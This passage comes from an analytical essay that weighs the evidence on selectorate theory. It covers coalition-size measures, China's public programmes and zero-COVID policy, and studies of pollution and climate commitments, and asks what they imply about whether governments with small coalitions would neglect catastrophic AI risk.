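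The founders replied in the same issue with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues 2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization but rejected the conclusion that coalition size (W) does not predict public and private goods. Their new tests used no residuals and controlled for the elements of democracy other than W. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction for 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more of the variation between countries than the other elements of democracy did.

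These results and Clarke and Stone's can both be correct, because the two teams controlled for different things. Clarke and Stone held the whole democracy score constant, including the competitive elections that raise W. Morrow and colleagues held constant only the parts of democracy that W leaves out, so any benefit of competitive elections counts as an effect of coalition size. Their tests show that the features of democracy in W matter more than the rest, but not whether those features work by increasing the number of supporters a leader must please or in some other way, such as making it easier to vote out an incompetent government. A count of significant results also doesn't measure the size of the effects. In Clarke and Stone's corrections, the effects on health and literacy were significant but much smaller than the book had claimed.

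### The 2022 indicator

Two of the founders later replaced the five-step measure. The new W uses data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based in Sweden that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions in every year since 1789. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, give its exact formula, which has four components:

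- how independent the body that runs elections is;
- how independent opposition parties are from the government;
- how few barriers there are to forming a party;
- how open the succession is, which is low if leaders inherit power or come to it through the military or a single ruling party.

To put the four components on the same scale, they subtract each one's average across all countries and years and divide by its standard deviation, which reflects how widely the values spread. They then average the four and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The new measure takes thousands of distinct values, so it can separate autocracies that the old one grouped together.

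Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, compared their new measure of coalition size, W, with eight widely used measures of regime type by testing how well each predicted 30 measures of what governments provide. They used the Vuong test, which compares how well two rival models fit the same data, and the Akaike criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity. The new W generally did better, both across all countries and within democracies and non-democracies taken separately.

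The result within non-democracies is the most useful part for judging small-coalition rulers, because a general difference between democracies and autocracies can't explain it. Still, comparing which measure predicts best doesn't show what coalition size adds once democracy is held constant. That takes a regression that includes both measures. The new measure's ingredients are also hard to distinguish from those of democracy, since almost any definition of democracy would include independent election bodies and free opposition parties. In their study of institutional change, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith repeated the analysis with the Polity democracy score in place of W and got similar results. They present this as a sign that their findings are robust, which is fair, but it also suggests that the two measures are nearly interchangeable.

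That study raises another difficulty, because it finds that leaders change W themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated each leader's risk of a revolution or a coup in a given year from factors such as the leader's health, time in office and the state of the economy, then looked at how W changed from the year before to two years after. Leaders at greater risk from the masses tended to enlarge the coalition, and those at greater risk from insiders tended to shrink it. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual revolutions and coups did.

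Fear of an uprising can make public goods and the size of the winning coalition (W) rise together even if neither caused the other. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a sequence in which a leader expands public goods to buy off a revolt and then has to enlarge the coalition to match.

### A test with coalition size fixed in advance

A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter sets the size of the coalition. Bausch (2017), in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, had participants lead groups that competed for a prize. The leaders then distributed their winnings within their group and stood for re-election, which required the support of either a small or a large coalition.

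Bausch found that leaders who needed large coalitions relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed small ones gave private rewards to particular members. Bausch also found evidence for the loyalty norm. Members of small coalitions who had supported the leader later received more private rewards than members who had not, but past support brought no advantage in large coalitions.

This is good evidence that the incentives in the model affect real people, who could have ignored them out of fairness or habit. It can't show how strong those incentives are for a head of state, who also has to consider ideology, the army and foreign powers. It also doesn't settle how leaders behave when they have more options, such as providing the club goods that Arena and Nicoletti expect from leaders of inclusive regimes.

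### Who belongs to a dictator's coalition

The theory is hardest to apply to autocrats, who matter most for the prediction that rulers with small coalitions neglect catastrophic AI risk. Its founders promoted it as a "power tool for explaining politics", but *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2015) sets out three problems with applying it to autocracies.

Gallagher and Hanson object that many autocracies have no working rules for replacing the leader, or have rules that nobody follows. In a democracy, the electoral system determines roughly how many votes a leader needs. If a dictator can be removed only by a conspiracy, the number of people he needs depends on who has weapons, who trusts whom and who happens to be in the capital. It is unclear what "selectorate" and "winning coalition" would refer to in such a country. Gallagher and Hanson also argue that the book's measures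 of the sizes of the winning coalition and the selectorate are flawed, which puts in doubt its central findings, including those on how long rulers survive. Finally, they argue that the assumptions of the 2003 version are too restrictive, which made the concept of a selectorate less useful than it had been in earlier work on authoritarian politics. They conclude that the theory is a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule.

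Bormann and colleagues responded to the measurement problem by trying to identify the supporters directly, using a dataset on ethnic groups' access to power. They defined W as the share of the population whose ethnic groups have representatives in the executive, and S as the share whose groups do not suffer political discrimination. Both measures are continuous, and W can never exceed S.

Bormann and colleagues tested their measure on foreign aid. According to the theory, donors give aid to buy policy concessions, and rulers with small coalitions sell them for less. The new measure fitted the data slightly better than the old one in two studies. In the first, on American aid, recipients with larger coalitions received less money, as predicted, but they were more likely to receive some aid, which contradicts the theory. Bormann and colleagues call their results mixed in this sense, and they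 warn that the measure will work less well where politics does not divide along ethnic lines. A dictator from an ethnic group with 90 percent of the population would score at least 0.9 on W, even if he depended on only a dozen generals.

*Behind the Throne* (Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of about 2,000 political regimes in almost 200 countries from 1789 to 2020, based on information from about 1,000 country experts. It records which social groups supported each regime, how large the coalition was and where its members mainly lived. A group counts as a supporter only if the regime would be substantially more likely to lose power without it. This condition is close to the theory's definition of the winning coalition and does not refer to elections.

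The same team used the data in *Who Rules?* (2025) to study how long regimes survive. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) summarise the results in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*. Regimes lasted longer when their coalitions were larger, and when their supporters came from more varied groups. An otherwise average regime with a single supporting group had about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4 percent for one with ten or more groups. The pattern held among autocracies and after controlling for the degree of democracy. Larger coalitions reduced the risk of a popular uprising but made no clear difference to the risk of a coup.

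This appears to conflict with the theory's claim that small coalitions help rulers keep power, but that claim is about individual leaders, while the new study measures the survival of regimes. A stable democracy can last for centuries while replacing its leaders every few years, whereas a dictator may rule for thirty years and have his regime end with him. A ruler who cares only about his own time in office could still prefer a small coalition, but one who wants his party or family to stay in power after him has a reason to broaden it.

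The study's outcome is survival, so it does not show whether narrowly supported regimes provide fewer public goods. Using its measure of coalition size to predict health, schooling or safety spending, with democracy held constant, would test the neglect prediction much better than any regression based on Polity scores.

### How much weight the prediction can bear

The evidence that survives correction is strongest for standard public goods. In Clarke and Stone's corrected regressions, three of the four education measures and seven of the ten health measures were still significantly associated with coalition size. The estimate for life expectancy was 2.74 years with a standard error of 0.66, giving a plausible range of about 1.4 to 4 years. That difference matters for a population, but a government's wealth and competence could easily outweigh it.

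The failures among core public goods result partly from the test itself. Civil liberties and political rights are so close to democracy that holding democracy constant leaves little for any other factor to explain. The loss of significance there is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than the results for spending, growth and war. The results for corruption are more worrying, because private rewards are half of the theory. If the corrected estimates are right, coalition size does little to help predict corruption once a country's wealth and democracy score are known.

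Modest effects on health and schooling roughly fit the model, since both raise tax revenue. The effect on AI safety measures that bring in no money could be larger. But none of the outcomes in the book's regressions measures protection against rare disasters, and a prediction of larger effects where there are no data deserves some suspicion. Pollution control is a closer parallel to AI safety than health or schooling, because it costs money now and mostly benefits people outside the coalition.

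Small W appears to predict somewhat fewer public goods on average, but researchers do not seem to have shown convincingly that this differs from the claim that autocracies provide fewer. The prediction is a reasonable starting assumption about a government one knows nothing else about, but a poor guide to any particular country, because average effects this small leave room for large exceptions. Some of the largest are in East Asia, where governments with small coalitions have run public programmes that reached most of the population.

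## China's large public programmes under a small coalition

China is the most important of these exceptions. The Communist Party has ruled without competitive elections since 1949, yet it has supplied standard public goods to hundreds of millions of people. In *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022), the World Bank and a Chinese government research centre estimate that the number of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell by close to 800 million over forty years. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2020 Country Report* (2020), which uses World Bank and United Nations data available in late 2019, gives a life expectancy of 76.5 years and reports that 7 percent of people lived on less than $3.20 a day. Chinese health officials have since reported a life expectancy of 79 for 2024.

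China's railways are still growing. By the end of 2025 the country had 165,000 km of track, including more than 50,000 km of high-speed line, the largest such network in the world. According to Xinhua's *China adds 1,625 km of new rail lines* (2026), rail investment reached 601.2 billion yuan (about $89 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, and passengers made 3.71 billion trips. The government plans about 60,000 km of high-speed line by 2030, according to Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology, expand network in 15th Five-Year Plan*. Both outlets are state-run, though the length of a rail network is hard to falsify.

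Schooling has improved less. In the Bertelsmann Stiftung figures, China scored 0.649 on the United Nations education index and 0.758 on the broader human development index, which also counts health and income, so education pulled the overall score down. The Party has also withheld almost all coordination goods, such as a free press.

### How large China's coalition is

On the 2003 book's index, China should score 0.25 or 0.5 out of 1 for coalition size. It gets one of the four points for its civilian government, and a second only if recruitment to the leadership counts as open. It gets the maximum score for selectorate size because it has an indirectly elected legislature. The newer indicator from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith should also place China near the bottom, since the Party controls elections and the succession.

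Gallagher and Hanson point out that China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical scores on the 2003 measures for nearly the whole period covered. Yet China and Vietnam grew rapidly after their market reforms, while North Korea stayed poor. China's score also did not change when its growth took off after 1978, so the measures cannot explain why the countries diverged or why China's growth accelerated.

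Counting people gives a much smaller coalition. According to a review published by the Foundation for Economic Education, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's popular book *The Dictator's Handbook* treats China's Party members as the real selectorate and members of the Party's Central Committee as the winning coalition. The Central Committee chosen in 2022 had 205 full members, and the Party has about 100 million. That makes W/S about two in a million, compared with 0.25 or 0.5 on the index.

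Specialists disagree about whether the Central Committee is the right body. Susan Shirk described "reciprocal accountability", in which top leaders appoint the officials who sit on the Central Committee and those officials have some influence over the leaders. Dali Yang replied that she neglected retired Party elders and the army. If Yang is right, a leader could lose power despite having the committee's votes.

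The experts who rated regimes for Knutsen and colleagues instead judged China's coalition to be large. They estimated what share of the population belonged to the groups supporting each regime, on a scale from about 1 percent or less to more than 30 percent. A statistical model converted their answers into scores, which in practice range from −3.9 to 2.9. China in the 2000s scored about 1.7, slightly above the median democracy at 1.6, and Knutsen and colleagues call it a "quintessential large-coalition regime".

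These measures differ partly because far fewer people may be needed to keep a Chinese leader in power than to keep the Party in power. But if the regime's supporters also constrain the leader, because he would lose power if the Party did, then China's public programmes are much less surprising. In that case, selectorate theory would be wrong that one can infer coalition size from electoral institutions, but its claim that large coalitions produce public goods could still hold.

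### The wider East Asian pattern

Hanson and Gallagher think that who belongs to the coalition matters more than its size. They compare Taiwan, the two Koreas, Vietnam, and China before and after 1978, and argue that the coalitions differed little in size. In Mao's China and in North Korea, power lay with party, government and military elites who favoured state-owned heavy industry. In South Korea and Taiwan, land reform had removed the old landed elite, and rulers had to accommodate private business. Export manufacturers needed a stable currency and educated, healthy workers, so policies that suited a narrow group also benefited most of the population. The same governments kept labour under tight control.

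China's reformers changed the coalition's membership without making it much bigger. Deng Xiaoping sent dozens of officials to see how far neighbouring capitalist economies had pulled ahead. His government let provinces and state firms keep more of what they earned, which gave provincial officials a reason to support him against hardliners in the capital. Vietnamese reformers divided provinces in a way that raised reformers' share of the Central Committee.

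External danger had a similar effect. Richard Doner, Bryan Ritchie and Dan Slater argued in 2005 that elites build capable states when they face unrest, hostile neighbours and a shortage of natural resources at the same time. They concluded, according to a summary by GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, that constraints on elites are not confined to democracies. South Korea and Taiwan had communist rivals that claimed their territory, and neither had oil revenue to rely on.

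Hanson and Gallagher claim that the coalitions in these countries were similar in size, but they set aside the problem of measuring them. The claim is therefore an assumption, and the expert ratings for China cast doubt on it. Their argument is also easy to fit to events afterwards, because anyone can look at a country that grew and conclude that its elite must have wanted growth. We could use it to predict policy only if we knew the elite's preferences before seeing the policy.

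Evidence from the same region also supports the theory. *Selectorate Theory in Hybrid Regimes* compares Hong Kong, where the 1997 handover changed the political system from outside, with Singapore, which had no such change. It finds that public goods increase with coalition size. Two rich cities are a narrow basis for a general rule, but this comparison separates coalition size from a country's fixed characteristics better than one between China and North Korea can.

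Even so, outcomes under small coalitions vary widely. Gallagher and Hanson cite work by Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira, who found both the best and the worst economic performances among autocracies. The Chinese Communist Party presided over the famine of the Great Leap Forward and, two decades later, over one of the fastest reductions in poverty on record. For AI risk, this variation could matter more than the average, because where global safety depends on the least careful country, one reckless government could endanger everyone even if small-coalition governments are careful on average.

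### Growth that raises revenue

The model can explain the railways simply. A ruler with few supporters still provides public goods that pay for themselves through taxes, and Chinese leaders could raise the productivity of a huge population. The same reasoning fits roads, vaccines and primary schools, as well as China's greater success in reducing poverty than in expanding political rights.

This explanation is incomplete because it applies equally to North Korea, whose rulers would also have gained from a richer population. Hanson and Gallagher answer that North Korean reforms had to protect the military and industrial groups on which the leadership depended.

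The same argument gives a ruler little reason to spend on preventing rare catastrophes. In Zeilberger's example, a ruler with 300 supporters has revenue of about 104,200 a round. If an accident with a 1 percent chance in each round would halve her revenue for that round, her expected loss is 521, so on revenue grounds alone she would spend up to half a percent of her income to prevent it. If she thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, she would spend about 5. A ruler who builds railways for their revenue would therefore fund some protection for power grids and ports, but very little against an AI disaster she considers remote.

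### Fear of unrest

Between 1997 and 2001, Chinese state enterprises laid off more than 30 million people. Many observers expected an uprising, because these workers had enjoyed lifetime jobs and generous benefits. According to Hanson and Gallagher, the government expanded a minimum-income guarantee, unemployment insurance and pensions, and it often paid striking workers their unpaid wages while arresting the strike organisers. Only a handful of protests united workers from different workplaces, and none of the protests by laid-off state workers crossed regional boundaries.

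The Party could do this because the same institutions handled both tasks. A workplace Party cell or neighbourhood committee knew who needed help and who was organising a protest. That supports the objection that the theory's model of rebellion wrongly treats pensions and press freedom as one good. Bueno de Mesquita himself came close to conceding this in a 2005 article with George Downs, which attributed the survival of governments like China's to their ability to supply some public goods and withhold others. Gallagher and Hanson note that the article did not mention the winning coalition.

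Fear of unrest explains the spending on laid-off workers well, but it applies to grievances that people already have. A laid-off worker knows that his pension is missing, while hardly anyone knows whether a laboratory has tested its model for dangerous capabilities. Political credit also depends on what people can see. The National Bureau of Statistics of China begins its *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) by placing the year's development under the strong leadership of the Central Committee, with Xi Jinping at its core. A government can claim credit this way for a new railway, but not easily for preventing an accident. A ruler who fears unrest therefore has much more reason to act on AI risk after a frightening incident, or if the public becomes worried, than before.

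### Officials competing for promotion

Another explanation is the incentives of officials below the top leadership. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding China's Political System*, leaders and institutions with different interests commonly compete at every level. Higher officials decide who gets promoted, and in the reform era they judged local leaders mainly by economic growth and foreign investment. A county Party secretary who wanted a better post had to deliver both, whether or not he cared about the county's residents.

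Yao (2018), in *Political Equality, Coalition Formation, and Economic Performance in Autocracies*, gives a reason for the ruler to want such people on his side. He argues that an autocrat prefers a larger coalition because it creates more wealth for him to share in, while the groups already in it prefer a smaller one so that they can keep its privileges to themselves. This reverses the usual selectorate argument, in which the ruler gains from keeping the coalition small. Yao adds that a coalition is stable only if its member groups have similar political power. His account fits Deng's alliance with the provinces but does less to explain why a later leader might narrow the coalition again.

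China's campaigns for cleaner air and safer mines show that promotion targets can improve safety as well as growth, but such targets work best when results arrive within an official's term. Suppose a local AI facility has a 1 percent chance each year of a serious accident. An official who ignores the danger and moves on after four years has a 96 percent chance of leaving before an accident happens. The central government could reward him for inspections instead of outcomes, but then it would have to check that the inspections were real. Officials who depend on good reports also have a reason to hide small failures, which are often the only warning of a large one.

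### Projects that also pay insiders

Large programmes also create contracts that can reward supporters, and railways need enormous quantities of steel, cement and machinery. In 2013 a Chinese court convicted Liu Zhijun, the former railway minister who had overseen much of the high-speed expansion, of taking about 64.6 million yuan in bribes. The network still serves the public, since passengers use it. Dongshu Liu's dissertation, *The Strategic Balance between the Public and Allies*, treats satisfying both groups as a general problem that China's leaders must solve to survive.

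Of the four explanations, this one would make spending the most misleading sign of how seriously a government takes AI risk, because a large safety budget could coexist with weak safety rules. It predicts generous funding for data centres, testing facilities and safety institutes, because all of them involve buildings, equipment and jobs. But it predicts little support for delaying a profitable model or closing an unsafe laboratory, which would cost insiders money.

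### Zero-COVID

China's response to COVID-19 is a harder test of the theory, because it protected the whole population at great expense. On 23 January 2020 the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. For almost three years it tried to eliminate every outbreak through border controls, mass testing, compulsory quarantine and lockdowns, including one that confined most of Shanghai's 25 million residents for about two months in 2022. By early December 2022 mainland China had officially recorded just over 5,000 deaths, compared with more than a million in the United States.

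Revenue alone cannot explain the last year of China's zero-Covid policy. The economy grew by 3 percent in 2022, well short of the government's target of around 5.5 percent, and the people most at risk from the virus were old and mostly retired. Lockdowns also protected critics of the Party, so they were not a club good for its supporters. A ruler who depends on a small coalition, by the theory's classification, spent heavily on a public good, which is strong evidence against the simplest form of the neglect prediction.

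After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a national system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to Beijing. Steven Lee Myers reported in the *New York Times* in March 2020 that local officials in Wuhan had bypassed the system when the new virus appeared because they feared sharing bad news. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. The government had paid for protection against a rare disaster after experiencing one, but local officials' incentives weakened that protection when it was needed.

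The second failure came when the controls ended. In May 2022 Cai, Deng and colleagues projected in *Modeling transmission of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron in China* that about 1.55 million people would die if the virus spread without controls. They found that vaccinating the elderly and supplying antiviral drugs would greatly reduce the toll. By November only about 40 percent of people over 80 had received a booster. Late that month, protests broke out in several cities after a fire killed ten people in Urumqi, where residents had been living under restrictions. On 7 December, at the start of winter, the government dropped most of its controls.

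Officials reported 59,938 COVID-related deaths in hospitals between 8 December and 12 January, a figure that left out people who died at home. Independent estimates are far higher:

| Source | Period and population | Estimated deaths | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* | December to February, all ages | 1.41 million | 1.14 to 1.73 million |
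| Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* | December and January, aged 30 and over | 1.87 million | 0.71 to 4.43 million |

Xiao and colleagues' range is wide because they extrapolated from obituaries at three universities and from internet searches. Their central estimate amounts to about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people, compared with roughly 3.3 per 1,000 in the United States by early 2023. The top of their range is about 3.1, almost the same as the American figure. The policy probably saved many lives overall, but better preparation for its end could have saved many more.

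It is uncertain how much the protests caused the reversal. The government had already eased some rules on 11 November, the Omicron variant was escaping control, and local authorities were running short of money for testing. The protests may have decided the timing. If so, fear of unrest, which had earlier helped to sustain the protection, also helped to end it before the elderly were safe.

Xi's personal authority may have mattered more than any of these pressures. He had identified himself with the policy and defended it at the Party congress in October 2022, which made it risky for officials to plan openly for its failure. The same authority could help with AI, since a leader convinced of a danger can impose expensive precautions on a whole country within days. But the precautions would depend on his judgment, and few people around him would have an incentive to tell him if they weren't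 working.

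## Regime type, pollution control and environmental treaties

Pollution allows a wider comparison of governments than China's pandemic policy does, because nearly every country has some and researchers have measured it for decades. As with an unsafe AI laboratory, some people profit from an activity that endangers others.

Who is harmed depends on the pollutant. Sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from burning coal and oil, causes smog and acid rain. Most of its victims live in the country that emits it, so controlling it is a domestic public good, like domestic AI safety. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and warms the planet for centuries. A government that cuts it pays now, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners and people not yet born, so climate policy is closer to international restraint on AI.

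According to *Downwind and Out*, the locations of coal-fired power stations in the United States reflect a strategy of keeping pollution away from the county or state that hosts them. Elected officials run those counties and states, but the people downwind can't vote for them.

### Coalition size and air pollution

Cao and Ward (2015), in *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons*, tested selectorate theory on air pollution and found little support for it in its original form. They argue that a large coalition gives a leader a reason to provide clean air but not the means. Writing rules, inspecting factories and collecting fines takes a capable state. Clean air also takes years to achieve, so a leader who doubts the regime will last has little reason to start.

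Their modified theory therefore predicts public goods only where the coalition is large enough, the state capable enough and the regime durable enough. The data on air pollution fitted this version. Democracies that met all three conditions, which they call core democracies, controlled pollution better than autocracies did.

That comparison alone does not show how much coalition size contributes, because core democracies also differ from many autocracies in the other two respects. Weak states fail to provide clean air whatever their leaders want, which can make coalition size look unimportant in a worldwide sample. The countries that can build the most advanced AI systems are not weak states, so if Cao and Ward are right, coalition size should matter more among them than in the average country. There are too few of these countries to test this statistically.

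### How a capable autocracy can pollute more

State capacity seems to work differently under autocrats. In *State Capacity and the Environmental Investment Gap in Authoritarian States* (2012, published 2014), Ward, Cao and Mukherjee model a ruler who wants to maximize his income over his time in office. He stays in power by giving private goods to a small group of supporters, and public goods don't help him stay there. Their model is harsher than the original selectorate model, in which supporters also value public goods.

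The ruler can still invest in three things that raise his future income: infrastructure (I), such as roads and power stations, environmental protection (E) and the state's own capacity (C). His income from the economy is

Y = A · I^α · E^β · C^γ

where A is a constant and the exponents α, β and γ measure how productive each investment is for him. Each extra unit of the same thing adds less than the one before. He therefore spreads his money until the last dollar spent on each brings in the same amount, which means that his spending on infrastructure and on protection ends up in the ratio α to β.

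Ward and colleagues assume that building infrastructure damages the environment, so that environmental quality depends on the gap between I and E. At the ruler's best choice, this gap is

I − E = M · (α/p_I − β/p_E) / (α + β + γ)

where M is the total value of the three stocks after he has invested, and p_I and p_E are the prices of infrastructure and protection. A more capable state has a larger M. The gap then widens as long as infrastructure brings the ruler more income for its price than protection does.

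Suppose both prices are 1, α is 0.4, β is 0.1 and γ is 0.3. A ruler with a total of 80 to spend puts 40 into infrastructure, 10 into environmental protection and 30 into state capacity, so the gap between infrastructure and protection is 30. A ruler with 160 spends 80, 20 and 60, and the gap is 60. The second ruler has dirtier air even though he spends twice as much on protection.

The result depends on measuring damage by the difference between infrastructure (I) and protection (E). Protection is a quarter of infrastructure in both countries, so they would be equally clean if damage depended on the ratio. The difference is more natural if each unit of protection cancels a fixed amount of smoke, but the model cannot show whether it does.

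Ward and colleagues then studied pollution in 39 to 46 autocracies between 1980 and 2003. They measured state capacity by tax revenue as a share of national income, and by how much tax a government collected relative to the amount expected from its economy. More capable autocracies emitted more sulphur dioxide and carbon dioxide per person and discharged more organic waste into their water. The effect was modest, with a difference of one standard deviation in capacity going with roughly 7 percent more sulphur dioxide. When they compared each country with itself over time, the link held in five of six tests.

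They also used the Polity democracy score, which runs from −10 to 10, to check whether the pattern was specific to autocracies. The link between capacity and pollution weakened as the score rose. It disappeared at around −3 for sulphur dioxide and around 3 for the other two pollutants, well below 6, the score at which researchers usually classify a country as a democracy.

Ward and colleagues also found that single-party regimes emitted much more sulphur dioxide than military regimes, even after controlling for a communist past, which fits poorly with selectorate theory. They suggest that ruling parties have larger groups to satisfy and so must spend more on private rewards, leaving less for public goods. But in the original selectorate model, public goods increase with coalition size even when total spending on private rewards also rises. Either single-party regimes do not have larger coalitions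 in the theory's sense, or something else about them, such as a preference for heavy industry, outweighs the effect of coalition size.

The same logic could apply to AI safety. A capable small-coalition government could fund more safety research every year and still become more dangerous if its spending on powerful systems grew faster. A safety budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the government's AI development.

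### What voters want

Selectorate theory treats clean air as something that everybody wants. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and Everything in Between*, von Stein (2020) argues instead that the effect of elections on the environment depends on what citizens want, and that the effect of civil liberties depends on which groups in society hold power. Voters in a poor country may prefer cheap electricity to clean air, and freedom of association helps industrial lobbies as well as environmental groups.

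Her data cover about 150 countries. When she included elections and civil liberties in the same analysis, freer and fairer elections were associated with higher energy use and higher emissions of greenhouse gases, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Of her six measures, they were associated with a better result only on the share of land under protection. Stronger civil liberties were associated with lower emissions of all three kinds, but they did less to hold down greenhouse gases and energy use in countries with a large manufacturing sector.

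Some of these estimates are fragile because countries with fair elections usually have strong civil liberties too (the correlation is 0.79). Von Stein ran standard checks for this problem and considers the results robust. But the estimated effect of civil liberties on sulphur dioxide changes from clearly negative in the joint analysis to clearly positive when she leaves out elections and adds manufacturing. The finding on elections is more stable, since it keeps its sign for sulphur dioxide either way.

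Escher and Walter-Rogg (2023), in *The Effects of Democratic and Nondemocratic Institutions on CO2 Emissions*, studied 66 democracies and 69 autocracies separately, using data from 1990 to 2020. In democracies, long-run carbon dioxide emissions were lower where civil society participated more and access to political power was more equal. In autocracies, they were lower where local and regional democracy was stronger. Social equality also slowed yearly emissions growth in autocracies, more so where the leader depended on a ruling party and less so where the military had influence. This agrees with Hanson and Gallagher's point that the coalition's membership can matter more than its size.

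These results weaken the inference that a large coalition leads to more of this particular public good. A leader with many supporters has to give them something they all value, which may be economic growth. If most voters enjoy cheap AI services and few worry about catastrophe, a large coalition could push a government towards faster development.

### China's clean-air campaign

Ward and colleagues noted a possible exception to their rule. If pollution became so bad that protecting the environment brought a ruler more income than another power station, his state's capacity would start to benefit it. They thought China might be close to this point, because its plan for 2011 to 2015 emphasised the environment and its premier had lowered the growth target partly for environmental reasons.

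China had already made one serious attempt to cut pollution in its plan for 2006 to 2010, which required sulphur dioxide emissions to fall 10 percent from their 2005 level. In *Effectiveness and cost of air pollution*, Stoerk (2018) compared provinces with stricter and looser targets and found that a target stricter by one standard deviation reduced emissions by 6 percent in the official data. Local officials had every reason to exaggerate, but NASA satellite readings confirmed that the improvement was real, showing an effect of 11 percent.

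The larger campaign followed the winter of 2012–13, when smog covered much of northern China for weeks. In September 2013 the government announced targets for fine particles, known as PM2.5, which are small enough to pass deep into the lungs. The region around Beijing had to cut them by about 25 percent by 2017, the Yangtze River Delta by 20 percent and the Pearl River Delta by 15 percent. The next spring Premier Li Keqiang declared war on air pollution.

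All three regions beat their targets, with official reductions of about 40, 34 and 28 percent. Beijing's annual average fell from 89.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 2013 to 58 in 2017 and 30.5 in 2024, which is still about six times the level the World Health Organization recommends. University of Chicago researchers using satellite data estimate a national decline of roughly 40 percent over about a decade, so the evidence for the decline does not come only from Chinese monitoring stations.

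China's campaign against smog provided a large public good, although the 2003 book's index places its government low on coalition size. Rising income probably explains part of the campaign, since Ward and colleagues found that sulphur dioxide emissions per person increase with national income up to a threshold and then decline. The smog was also visible to everyone, and the capital's elite breathed it too. The campaign counts against the claim that small-coalition rulers never provide such goods, but it does not show that they would act early, because China acted after decades of severe pollution.

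The political scientist Shiran Victoria Shen notes in her introduction, *An Inconvenient Truth*, that success also varied greatly even within the same place over time, despite the national directives. She attributes this to what she calls the political regulation wave. Local leaders control the inspectors, and they enforce pollution rules more or less strictly at different times in their terms, depending on what will win them promotion or re-election.

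In her conclusion, *Rethinking Local Governance and Accountability*, Shen compares official statistics with satellite estimates. She treats the official figures as a record of what local leaders wanted their superiors to believe. Before the central government made sulphur dioxide and fine particles official priorities, pollution rose and fell with local leaders' careers. After it made cutting sulphur dioxide a priority, both kinds of data show that enforcement followed the career cycle instead.

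Strong incentives to meet a target also produced some bad results. In the winter of 2017, officials in parts of northern China removed villagers' coal stoves before the gas heating was ready. In 2018, a court in Shanxi province convicted 16 people of tampering with air-quality monitors in the city of Linfen, including the head of the local environmental bureau.

### Climate commitments and emissions

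Most of the benefits of a government's efforts to limit climate change go to other countries. Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, nevertheless expected democracies to contribute more, partly on the basis of selectorate theory, and tested this on 185 countries between 1990 and 2004.

Their main innovation was to measure promises and results separately. The promises score runs from 0 to 1 and has four equal parts: whether and how quickly a country ratified the 1992 climate convention, whether and how quickly it ratified the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, whether it submitted its latest climate report on time, and how often it paid its dues on time. They measured results by carbon dioxide emissions per person, the growth of those emissions, and an index of emissions relative to a country's income.

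Democracies promised more. Each step up the seven-point scale of political rights added about 0.03 to the promises score, after controls for income, trade and other factors. Moving from China's rating, the lowest, to Canada's, the highest, added about 0.19. Their results varied by measure. Democracies had slightly lower emissions per person than less democratic countries that were otherwise similar, but their emissions grew at a similar rate, and they did significantly worse on the index adjusted for income.

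The country figures show how loose the connection was:

| Country | Promises score (0 to 1) | Average yearly change in greenhouse gas emissions per person, 1990–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.95 | −0.6% |
| Germany | 0.85 | −1.3% |
| Norway | 0.83 | +1.8% |
| China | 0.65 | +4.4% |
| Japan | 0.65 | +0.8% |
| United States | 0.63 | +0.1% |
| India | 0.60 | +2.9% |
| North Korea | 0.52 | −4.6% |

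Bättig and Bernauer call China a laggard on both promises and results, but its promises score equals Japan's and is slightly above that of the United States. Ratifying the Kyoto Protocol was easy for China because the treaty set no emission limit for developing countries. North Korea had the steepest fall in emissions in the table because its economy collapsed. A country can therefore score well on either measure without adopting policies to cut emissions.

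Bättig and Bernauer compared what countries had promised with what they achieved, and found that rich and democratic countries fell furthest short. Part of the shortfall came from transport, where democracies did worse than other countries at limiting the growth of emissions, perhaps because elected governments are reluctant to restrict how people travel. Canada, which is at the top of the democracy scale, had emissions far above its Kyoto Protocol target when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving the treaty.

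The countries facing the largest changes in climate did not promise more than less exposed countries, and their emissions grew faster. This weakens the idea that governments make sacrifices to protect themselves from disaster. However, no leader in the 1990s expected to lose office because of global warming, so we can infer little from this about how a ruler would respond to a danger he thinks could remove him.

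China's position has changed since then. It joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target, and in September 2020 Xi Jinping promised carbon neutrality before 2060. In September 2025 he pledged to cut net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. The pledge has no baseline year, so a higher peak would make the target easier to reach. The United States, which has a much larger coalition, left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

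Self-interest explains much of China's shift. Burning less coal also clears the air over Chinese cities, and China makes most of the world's solar panels, so the policy brings contracts to Chinese firms. That makes the promise easier to believe, but it is weak evidence that a small-coalition ruler will accept losses to benefit foreigners. American policy gives little evidence of willingness to accept such losses either, and a government of any type has a reason to leave emissions cuts to others.

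### When democracies weaken

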